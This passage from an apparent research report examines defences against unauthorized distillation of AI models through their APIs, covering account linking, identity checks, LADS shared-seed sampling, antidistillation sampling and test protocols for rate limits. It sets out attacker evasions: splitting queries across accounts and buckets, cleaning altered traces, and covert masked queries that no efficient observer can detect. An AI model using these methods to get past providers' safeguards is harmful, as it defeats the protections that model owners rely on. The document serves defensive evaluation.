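Missing a few accounts undoes much of this. If the provider links 90 of the 100, the group and the ten remaining accounts together obtain 11 million tokens a day, and the attacker finishes in 73 days. If the provider links only 50, the attacker finishes in 16 days. Still, 73 days is nine times as long as the attacker would need with no accounts linked. To cause the same delay without linking accounts, the provider would have to cut every customer's limit to a ninth.

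Pooling accounts would also strengthen other defences that keep a running total for each account, such as the computational puzzles of Dziedzic and colleagues. An attacker could no longer keep the puzzles easy by splitting queries across accounts.

The main danger is linking accounts that belong to different people. Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs, so even one accidental match per billion pairs would create about 50,000 false links. A simple method also groups accounts that are linked only through a third. If Ann shares a network address with Bob, and Bob shares a payment card with Carol, all three end up in one group, although Ann and Carol have nothing in common. Students in a hall of residence and customers of a mobile network often share an address, so a pooled limit would make them compete for one person's allowance.

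The provider can reduce these errors by requiring at least two kinds of evidence before it links accounts. It can also impose the pooled limit only when a detector such as MMD finds that the group's combined queries look like extraction. Grouping accounts provides the large windows that the detector needs, and checking their queries first helps spare honest groups. The mixed-traffic tests suggest that detection would work for unusual queries, but they do not test linking, because the researchers assembled the mixed windows themselves and did not have to identify which accounts belonged together.

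### What identity checks cost

A stricter approach is to make customers prove who they are, so that each person can hold only one account. The expense falls mainly on people who need many accounts, according to the earlier cost formula.

Identity checks burden honest users, who have to give an identity document or a payment record to a company that also stores their conversations. A leak could then connect a name to questions about an illness or a legal problem. Some people have no suitable document, and others, such as journalists or dissidents, have good reasons not to show one. Checking every free account would probably turn away far more of these people than distillers.

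Identity checks are also weaker against large operations than they seem, because a reseller can use real people's identities. Some customers of a mixed network are genuine, and an operator could pay others to open accounts. Where distillers buy access through resellers, as Anthropic alleges, the check identifies the person who opened the account, not the laboratory that receives the answers. Asking for proof of identity only when a customer wants a high limit seems more reasonable, but a distiller with thousands of small accounts never needs a high limit, so the provider still has to link the accounts.

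### Making extra accounts redundant

Diao and colleagues propose Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS), which changes the random numbers a model uses and does not require the provider to know who owns which account.

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token and then picks one at random using those probabilities, which is why the same prompt can get different answers. An image generator starts from random noise. In both cases the output is $x = G(q, \epsilon)$, where $q$ is the prompt, $\epsilon$ stands for all the random numbers and $G$ is a fixed calculation. A computer generates $\epsilon$ from a starting value called a seed, so the same prompt with the same seed gives the same output.

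Normally each request gets a fresh seed. The simplest form of LADS is for a model that takes no prompt, and works like this:

1. The provider counts how many outputs each account has received.
2. It turns the count $t$ into a seed by a secret rule that is the same for every account.
3. It generates the random numbers from that seed and produces the output as usual.

A person with one account notices no difference. Their first, second and third outputs use different seeds, so they are as varied as before, and the model hasn't changed. But a person with 100 accounts receives the same first output 100 times, then the same second output 100 times, and so on.

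With $K$ accounts that each send $T$ queries, the attacker pays for $KT$ outputs and gets only $T$ different ones. Diao and colleagues express the damage as a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a student's average error on the collected data and its average error on new data. With $n$ independent outputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{gap} \le 2\,\mathfrak{R}_n + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

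where $B$ is the largest possible error on one example and $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how easily the student can fit random noise. For many kinds of model, $\mathfrak{R}_n$ also shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Normally $n = KT$, so the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{KT}$. Under LADS $n = T$, and it shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

In the earlier example, $K = 100$ accounts collect $T = 1{,}000$ traces each in eight days. The bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 0.003$ without LADS and to $1/\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 0.03$ with it, ten times larger. To reach the lower figure under LADS, each account would have to send 100,000 queries, which takes 800 days at the same rate. A perfect pooled limit would impose the same delay, but LADS does so without requiring the provider to link any accounts.

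LADS therefore works only with a rate limit, which keeps $T$ small. LADS does nothing against an attacker who collects everything through one large account, as customers in the providers' top tiers can.

### Adding prompts

Real customers send different prompts, and sharing a seed between an algebra question and a request for a poem achieves nothing. The full version of LADS therefore sorts prompts into buckets by meaning and counts each customer's prompts in each bucket separately. The seed depends on the bucket and the count, so every customer's fifth question in the school arithmetic bucket gets the same seed.

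This weakens the guarantee. If the attacker's task touches $N$ buckets, the bound becomes

$$\text{gap} \le 2\,\mathfrak{R}_{NT} + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2NT}} + 2L_\ell(1+L_G)R + BN\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2KT}}.$$

The first two terms now shrink like $1/\sqrt{NT}$. The third depends on $R$, the greatest distance between a prompt and the centre of its bucket, and on how strongly a small change in the prompt can change the output ($L_G$) and the student's error ($L_\ell$). The last term accounts for random differences in how often the attacker's prompts fall into each bucket. With 100 accounts and 10 buckets, the first two terms are about three times as large as without LADS, instead of ten times. With 100 or more buckets, the theorem shows no disadvantage in those terms.

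The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the attacker's error, whereas a provider would want a lower bound, which would guarantee that the student does badly. This matters little for the version without prompts, because the outputs are exact copies and the student clearly learns nothing new from them. It matters more with prompts, because the outputs are only related. The proof assumes that a small change in the prompt causes only a small change in the output, but changing one number in a mathematics problem can alter every later step.

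### What the experiments found

For images, Diao and colleagues gave an attacker 50 accounts with 20,000 queries each and trained a small image generator on the million outputs. They scored the generator with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated pictures with real ones and is lower when they are more alike.

They varied two settings at once. One was the share of the random noise that accounts had in common, and the other was the probability that the provider put a prompt in the right bucket. (The bucket setting has no effect when accounts share no noise.)

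| Both settings | FID, student of the larger teacher | FID, student of the smaller teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 8.50 | 9.39 |
| 0.7 | 9.20 | 9.75 |
| 0.9 | 21.09 | 22.67 |
| 1.0 | 29.8 | 25.94 |

LADS ruins the student model when the sorting is perfect but hardly affects it at 0.7. Diao and colleagues conclude that LADS may remain effective when the sorting is imperfect, but the table supports this only for small imperfections.

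For text, the teacher was Qwen3.5-397B, an open Alibaba model, with its reasoning mode switched off. The teacher rephrased each training question nine times, and the ten versions represented the queries of an attacker with multiple accounts. Versions in the same bucket received the same seed with a probability of 0.7. All scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Test | Student | Before training | Without LADS | With LADS | Share of the gain kept |
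|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 64 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 74 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 61 |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 81 |
| HumanEval (code) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 56 |

(For GSM8K, the paper's running text gives smaller gains under LADS than its table does. The scores agree with the table.)

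LADS lowered the students' scores by 5 to 13 points, but in every case they kept more than half of their gains. That is a useful reduction for a defence that leaves each honest user's answers as good as before. LADS doesn't prevent distillation, and even a perfect version couldn't be expected to, because the attacker would still get one independent answer to every question. A comparison with a student trained on exactly one answer per question would have shown how close LADS came to that limit.

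The experiment probably also favours the defence. Diao and colleagues used 7,500 buckets for each mathematics dataset and 20,000 for code, or about one bucket for each original question. A provider that doesn't know which questions an attacker will ask has to divide up all possible prompts in advance, so its buckets would fit any particular dataset less well. The experiment also didn't cover long reasoning traces, the most valuable outputs for a distiller. Two traces from the same seed but slightly different prompts may soon diverge.

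### When one person is not one account

An attacker can avoid most of the overlap by giving each account different prompts. Let $a_{k,i}$ be the number of prompts that account $k$ has sent in bucket $i$. In each bucket, the account with the most prompts determines how many different seeds the attacker sees, so the total is

$$\sum_i \max_k a_{k,i}.$$

Suppose again that 100 accounts send 1,000 prompts each. If each account spreads its prompts evenly over 100 buckets, it sends ten to each, and the attacker sees 1,000 different seeds. If each account instead sends all its prompts to a different bucket, the attacker sees 100,000 seeds, so the defence has no effect.

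Diao and colleagues recognise this strategy and reply that an attacker would have to work out the secret buckets, which is difficult, though they admit that this doesn't guarantee protection. But an attacker may not need the exact boundaries. If one account asks only about geometry and another only about probability, their prompts will mostly fall into different buckets whatever the provider's secret rule. The experiments with noisy sorting don't show whether LADS would withstand this, because they simulate random mistakes by the provider, not a deliberate division of work by the attacker. Diao and colleagues also expect LADS to work less well against an attacker who wants broad ability, since that attacker's prompts would fall into many buckets anyway.

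Honest users don't always match the assumption either. LADS preserves what each account receives, but not what several accounts receive together. If two classmates ask the same essay question in the same words, and it is the first question each has asked on the subject, they could get the same essay. Twenty employees who each ask for advertisement ideas could get far fewer ideas between them than they expected. Diao and colleagues mention academic evaluations that run from many accounts, and suggest that providers offer approved users a way around the shared seeds.

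The provider could also count all prompts from an organisation with many seats together, as if the seats were one account. The organisation's employees would then receive independent answers. But so would a distiller who registered as an organisation with 100 seats, so the provider would have to cap the organisation's total use.

### What no observer can detect

If a common assumption in cryptography is true, a provider could not recognise some attacks from the queries alone, even if it linked every account correctly and saw everything the attacker asked.

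The assumption concerns learning parity with noise (LPN). Somebody chooses a secret string $s$ of $n$ bits and publishes many random strings $a$, each with an extra bit that shows whether $a$ and $s$ both have a 1 in an odd number of places. Without errors, about $n$ examples give a system of equations that a computer can solve quickly, much as Tramèr and colleagues solved for a model's weights. In LPN, some of the extra bits are wrong, and the errors spread through the calculation. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the naive solution, which needs only about $n$ examples but tries all $2^n$ possible secrets, or about $10^{30}$ for $n = 100$. Faster methods exist, but cryptographers believe that none is fast enough to be practical for large $n$.

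In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) used this to hide the purpose of a query. Their simplest case is a teacher $f$ that computes such a parity, so that $f(q \oplus m) = f(q) \oplus f(m)$, where $\oplus$ adds bits and drops the carry. The learner first asks about random strings. It then combines some of them into a mask $m$, adds the mask to the query $q$ that it wants answered, and sends $q \oplus m$. Since it knows the answers for the strings in the mask, it can compute $f(m)$ and remove it from the reply to get $f(q)$.

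An observer could otherwise notice that the new query is a sum of earlier ones and the hidden query, so the learner also flips a few random bits of the mask. Detecting the pattern would then require solving a version of learning parity with noise (LPN), so all the queries look random to any efficient observer. The flipped bits sometimes spoil an answer, but the learner can tolerate that. Canetti and Karchmer extended the method to small decision trees and pointed out that it would get past defences such as PRADA.

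Karchmer later turned this into a theorem about every defence that judges customers by their queries. Such a defence is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches anyone who is copying the model. If a strong form of the LPN assumption holds, no efficient defence of this kind can be both complete and sound for every model that a reasonably small decision tree can represent. This is because a provider that has to accept honest customers whose queries look random also has to accept an attacker whose queries look exactly the same.

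The theorem doesn't directly cover language models. Its teacher is a decision tree that takes strings of bits as input, and an attacker can send any string. Random strings of words would immediately stand out among ordinary prompts to a language model. But distillers of language models hardly need the covert attack, which is useful only where random examples don't teach the student enough. A student language model learns well from ordinary questions, which already look legitimate.

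The theorem also does not rule out other kinds of defence, such as changing the answers, checking who is asking, or capping the number of queries. Covert learning needs extra queries to build its masks, so a cap that covers all of the attacker's accounts would slow it more than it would slow an undisguised attack.

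## How should a rate-based defence be tested?

The share of requests a limit blocks doesn't measure how well it protects a model. Suppose two attackers each have an account in Anthropic's Start tier, where the limit for Opus 5.5 allows 50 traces of 8,000 tokens a minute. One sends 50 requests a minute, and the API rejects none of them. The other uses a badly written program that sends 500 a minute, and the API rejects 90% of them. Both attackers collect 50 traces a minute, so they can train the same student.

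The number of banned accounts is no better as a measure. In the earlier eight-day example, banning 400 accounts did not delay an attacker who replaced each one immediately. The bans added $15,000 to the attacker's costs, but that figure can't be calculated from the number of bans alone. The number can also rise because more people are attacking. Anthropic's estimate that distillers now harvest 90 to 99% less reasoning describes the data they get, not what a student model can learn from it.

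A test should measure how good a student the attacker can train by a given date and on a given budget, with and without the defence. The most useful experiments so far are on a defence that alters the teacher's answers. Its effectiveness depended on how many queries the attacker could send.

### Answers that harm the student

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed changing how a provider picks the teacher's tokens, so that the answers stay mostly correct but a student trained on them gets worse. The provider doesn't know which student an attacker will use, so it tests the effect on its own small proxy model.

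Ideally, the provider would work out, for every possible next token, how much training on that token would increase the proxy's error on some task. That would take a separate training step for each token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues found a much cheaper approximation:

1. The provider calculates once in which direction, $g$, the proxy's weights $\theta$ would have to move for its error to grow fastest.
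2. It makes a second copy of the proxy and moves the weights a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in that direction, which makes this copy slightly worse.
3. For each candidate token $v$, it compares the probabilities that the two copies assign:

$$\hat\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p_{\theta+\epsilon g}(v) - \log p_{\theta}(v)}{\epsilon}.$$

4. It then picks the next token with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p_{\text{teacher}}(v) + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(v)\right).$$

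The worse copy favours tokens that would make the proxy worse if it trained on them. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is.

In the experiments, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the proxy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was a Llama model of similar size. A provider can also make its answers less useful to students by raising the temperature, but training on those answers did more harm than good only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. Antidistillation sampling could have the same effect while the teacher was still right 70% of the time.

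However, honest users would notice the difference. In one example at about that accuracy, the teacher's output began with stray words such as "fiber" and a refusal to help with sales calculations, then gave a correct calculation of a painter's sales.

### Twice as many queries

Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with stronger attackers, using the same three models and a data budget of $D = 5{,}231$ GSM8K problems. They tested the defence at five strengths, all of which left the teacher at least 70% accurate. Against a naive attacker, who sends each problem once, the strongest setting reduced the teacher's accuracy by about 20% and the student's by about 40%, leaving the student less accurate than it was without distillation.

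Libon and colleagues first let the attacker clean the text without sending more queries, so $Q = D$. Altered answers often repeat the same text. The junk in the example about Larry's dog was mostly the letters "xD" repeated dozens of times. Automatically deleting such repetitions was enough to raise the student above its undistilled score at all five strengths. Having another language model remove more junk worked even better, leaving the student with losses about as large as the teacher's. Discarding wrong answers made little difference.

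They then raised the query budget $Q$ in steps from $D$ to $4D$ (20,924 queries) and let the attacker retry problems that the teacher had got wrong. The student improved steadily as $Q$ grew. At the three weakest settings, a budget of $2D$ brought it almost to the accuracy it reached with unaltered answers. Changing one feature of the interface profile $P$ weakened the defence further at every budget.

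Doubling the query budget at this scale takes another 5,231 queries. If an answer takes 500 tokens, these cost about $52 at Opus 5.5 prices, and a new account allowed 1 million tokens a day can send them in under three days.

GSM8K comes with the correct answers, so the attacker in this experiment could easily tell which problems to retry, an advantage other attackers may lack. Someone distilling legal drafting would have to judge the answers some other way. The experiment also covered only school mathematics and one small student model, and Libon and colleagues were trying to show that the verdict can change, not to find the best attack.

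### The matched-utility budget

A tester still has to decide how large a $Q$ to assume. Libon and colleagues suggest basing it on honest users. If the defence makes the teacher wrong more often, people who need a correct answer will ask again, and there is no reason to suppose that an attacker won't. The "matched-utility budget" is therefore

$$Q = D\,\bar n,$$

where $\bar n$ is the average number of attempts an honest user needs to get a correct answer.

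The average number of attempts needed to solve a problem, $\bar n$, can be higher than 1 divided by the teacher's accuracy. Suppose the teacher always solves half the problems and solves each of the others on 40% of attempts. The easy problems take one attempt each and the hard ones take 2.5 on average, so $\bar n$ is 1.75. The teacher's accuracy is 70%, and 1/0.7 is only 1.43. With 5,231 problems, an $\bar n$ of 1.75 gives a budget of 9,154 queries.

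The student recovered almost completely with the matched-utility budget at the stronger settings, where honest users would also have to retry most. Libon and colleagues estimated this result from the budgets they had tested and did not run the matched budget separately. The matched budget is probably too low, because they left out problems that the teacher failed to solve in 16 attempts.

The matched-utility budget is a sensible minimum for testing altered answers, but a provider can't use it to set a limit, because it fixes the number of queries per prompt and a limit restricts the total. In the example above, an honest user with ten questions needs about 18 queries and the attacker needs 9,154. A limit can easily allow the user's queries and stop the attacker's, unless the attacker splits them across accounts.

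### Limits and altered answers together

*DistillGuard* leaves rate limits out of its tests as "orthogonal" to defences that change the output. A provider can use both, but the results of Libon and colleagues suggest that testing them separately would be misleading. If altered answers force an attacker to send twice as many queries to train an equally good student, then under a rate limit the collection takes twice as long, just as if the limit had been halved. Without a rate limit, the extra queries take hardly any time, and altering the answers achieves little.

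Combining a rate limit with altered answers also affects honest users. A customer who may send 1,000 queries a day and needs an average of 1.75 attempts to get a correct answer gets only about 570 questions answered correctly each day. To find out whether the combination is worthwhile, a provider would have to compare it with a lower rate limit on unaltered answers that delays the attacker equally.

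### Attackers who train more cleverly

An attacker can also get more out of the same answers. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested a student that gives more weight to useful traces and needs no additional queries. For each trace $z$, the attacker estimates a value $v(z)$, which is how much a training step on that trace would reduce the student's error on a separate set of problems. Within each training batch, the trace then receives the weight

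$$w(z) = \frac{e^{\eta\,v(z)}}{\sum_{z'} e^{\eta\,v(z')}}.$$

When $\eta = 0$, all traces count equally, and Allouah and colleagues call the student passive. A larger $\eta$ gives almost no weight to a trace that degenerates into repeating one word.

They compared antidistillation sampling with Product-of-Experts, a defence of their own that needs less compute. Product-of-Experts blends the teacher's token probabilities with those of a small proxy, which makes the teacher less likely to produce text that the proxy could not have generated. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, and the last column gives the teacher's running time relative to normal.

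| Test | Defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K | antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH | none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0× |
| MATH | antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

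On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling appears to lower the student's score by 23 points, but it lowers the adaptive student's score by only 5, the same drop as the teacher's. Allouah and colleagues call the leakage they measured a lower bound, since a real attacker could also clean the traces or choose better prompts. Antidistillation sampling also nearly triples the time the teacher needs to answer, so a provider that didn't buy more hardware could serve only about a third as many answers. This would slow honest customers down much as a stricter rate limit would.

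Testers can also stop too early, before the student has undergone reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues found that all earlier studies had done this. They trained half-billion-parameter students on answers that antidistillation sampling had altered to different degrees. The altered answers initially produced worse students, but reinforcement learning almost eliminated the difference for the two weaker settings, which had reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10% and 30% in relative terms. Those students also did better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the altered answers were still worth collecting. The damage lasted only at a setting that cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%, too large a loss for any provider to sell the model.

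Their explanation resembles the cold start described earlier, in which distillation supplies the first successes that reinforcement learning builds on. A test that gives the student one attempt straight after distillation misses much of this benefit. The largest model they trained with reinforcement learning had only 3 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to large laboratories' models.

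The choice of attack can change the result as well. Liu and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling against three of the attacks in their benchmark, with 1,000 queries each. It lowered the QEDKS student's capability score from 63.3 to 59.8 and the ordinary distillation student's from 57.6 to 56.8, but the SODA student's score rose from 57.7 to 58.3. A provider that tested only QEDKS would have expected the defence to be much more useful against the other two attacks than it was.

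### What the student could do without the teacher

*DistillGuard* measures protection with a simple ratio, which it calls distillation effectiveness:

$$\text{DE} = \frac{\text{score of a student trained on defended answers}}{\text{score of a student trained on undefended answers}}.$$

If the ratio of the student's score with the defence to its score without it is 1, the defence had no effect. Jiang tested nine defences of three kinds (paraphrasing the answers, inserting wrong ones, and shortening them or removing the reasoning) on mathematics, programming and conversation. The ratio was between 0.93 and 1.03 in 26 of the 27 combinations. The exception was removing the reasoning, which lowered the student's score on MATH-500 from 67.8% to 31.4%, a ratio of 0.46.

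That result may overstate the protection. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 70.8% on MATH-500 before any training when Guha and colleagues tested it for OpenThoughts. The two studies may have scored answers differently, but if the numbers are comparable, distillation did not improve the student's mathematics, even with the full reasoning. The defence then had nothing to protect in mathematics, and an attacker who saw the score fall to 31.4% would go back to the original model.

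The ratio can't reveal this, because it leaves out what the student could do without the teacher. If that score is $S_0$, a better measure is the share of the gain that the attacker keeps:

$$\text{gain kept} = \frac{S_{\text{defended}} - S_0}{S_{\text{undefended}} - S_0}.$$

If the student gains nothing even without a defence, the denominator is zero or negative, and the experiment can't show whether the defence works. The tester then needs a better teacher or better training.

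$S_0$ should be the best score the attacker could reach with the same time and money but without access to this teacher. That may be far higher than the untrained student's score, since the attacker could use an open teacher, published outputs or reinforcement learning.

### Has anyone tested a rate limit directly?

None of these studies imposes a rate limit on an attacker and measures the resulting student. Libon and colleagues vary $Q$, as do Liu and colleagues, but neither group gives the attacker a deadline or accounts it could lose. Dziedzic and colleagues report both the time an attack took and the accuracy of the copy, but only for computational puzzles tested on small image classifiers. Providers may well have run direct tests without publishing them.

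Researchers have begun to discuss what a more realistic benchmark would need. According to Liu and colleagues, a position paper by Kurmanji, Au and colleagues (June 2026), *Benchmarking unauthorized distillation should be attack-defense co-evaluation under API constraints*, proposes testing four things separately: how an attacker actively acquires data, how well a student learns from a fixed dataset, how well the provider detects the attack, and how the provider intervenes. The paper doesn't include experiments. Separate tests would suit rate limits well, because a limit affects how much data the attacker acquires but not the content of each answer.

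### A test protocol

For the same reason, a test of a rate limit doesn't have to run in real time. The tester can use an open model as the teacher, generate a large pool of answers once, and calculate how many answers an attacker would have by the deadline under each limit. Training a student on that many answers then shows what the attacker would have achieved. Smaller datasets should be subsets of the larger ones, as in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, so that students differ in how much data they saw and not in which prompts were included.

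The attacker starts with a sum of money $C$ and a deadline. If each account costs $a$ and yields $y$ tokens before the deadline or a ban, the earlier cost formula, solved for the number of outputs, gives

$$N = \frac{C}{l\,(p + a/y)},$$

with $l$ the tokens per output and $p$ the price per token. The attacker may also be unable to find enough accounts. With 100 accounts that yield 2 million tokens each, the collection ends at 25,000 traces of 8,000 tokens, however much money is left. Providers have published too little about the price and lifetime of fraudulent accounts to settle on one value for either, so a test should cover a range.

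A provider could estimate $y$ by having its own staff run test accounts that behave like a distiller's. Records of real bans would underestimate $y$, because they include only the accounts the provider caught. Suppose that in a ten-day test with a limit of 1 million tokens a day, the provider bans 60 of 100 accounts after 2 million tokens each, and the other 40 survive and collect 10 million each. The average for the banned accounts is 2 million tokens, but the average for all 100 is 5.2 million. An adaptive attacker can also learn from the surviving accounts which behaviour to copy.

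The tester should choose prompts with the same care, because a test with random prompts alone would make a limit look more protective than it is. In the s1 experiments, a thousand carefully chosen traces produced a much better student than a thousand random ones. The tester should also try prompts from real users, which are hard to detect, and use an open model to filter out questions that don't need the protected teacher.

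For each dataset, the tester then trains students in several ways, including cleaning the data, weighting it and using reinforcement learning, and reports the best result. The tester should use different problems to choose the best student and to calculate its final score, to avoid reporting a lucky result. The tester should also put the same effort into training the student that has no teacher.

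Small tests can easily miss the effect of a limit. The standard error of a score near 50% on $n$ problems is $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, which is 1.4 percentage points on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K but 9 points on the 30 problems of AIME. Repeating the training several times is also important, because two students trained on the same data can differ.

*DistillGuard* measures the harm to honest users by comparing the teacher's scores with and without the defence. A rate limit would look harmless in this comparison because it doesn't lower the quality of the answers customers receive. But customers who reach the limit get no answer, so the tester should count refused requests as failures. If the API refuses 5% of honest requests and the teacher answers 80% of the rest correctly, customers get correct answers to 76% of their questions.

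The provider can replay records of past traffic under the new limit to estimate the share of requests it would refuse. It should report results separately for individuals, large organisations and new customers, since the limit could make the service useless to one of these groups even if the average refusal rate is low. The estimate may still be too low, because customers have already adapted to the old limit, and those who needed more may have left.

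If the defence also bans accounts, the tester needs a large sample of honest ones. When a detector raises no false alarms among $n$ honest accounts, the true false positive rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. For the four harmless batches in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, this is 53%. A provider that wants to show a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 honest accounts without a single false alarm.

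### A hypothetical results table

The results below are hypothetical. The attacker has $20,000 and ten days, pays $20 per million tokens and $50 per account, and wants traces of 8,000 tokens. The student's scores come from the rough curve fitted earlier to the OpenThoughts results on AIME 2024, which gives 54.3% at 100,000 examples and rises 4.1 points each time the number of examples doubles. The untrained student scores 15%, and the best student the attacker could train without this teacher scores 45%. The last column is a guess at the share of honest customers who reach the limit or give up on opening an account.

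| Defence (hypothetical) | Traces collected | Student's score | Gain kept over untrained student | Gain kept over best alternative | Honest customers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125,000 | 55.6% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Limit of 1 million tokens a day | 100,000 | 54.3% | 97% | 88% | 1% |
| Same limit, ban after 2 million tokens | 55,600 | 50.8% | 88% | 55% | 1% |
| Limit of 100,000 tokens a day, same bans | 35,700 | 48.2% | 82% | 30% | 12% |
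| Limit of 1 million, same bans, accounts cost $100 | 35,700 | 48.2% | 82% | 30% | 4% |

The attacker ends up with the same student model under either of the last two defences, but the stricter limit affects three times as many honest customers. Under that limit, no account reaches 2 million tokens in ten days, so no account is banned. A table of blocked requests and banned accounts would not show these effects.

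How effective a defence looks also depends heavily on the baseline. Even under the strictest defences, the attacker keeps 82% of the gain over the untrained student, so a provider might conclude that the defences aren't worth the trouble. But the attacker keeps only 30% of the gain over the best alternative, and may decide that the teacher isn't worth $20,000.

The assumed account lifetime matters almost as much. The table uses the average of 2 million tokens per account from the ban records. If the average is instead 5.2 million, as in the example with test accounts, the attacker in the third row collects about 84,000 traces. The student then scores 53.3% and keeps 78% of the gain over the best alternative, compared with 55% in the table.
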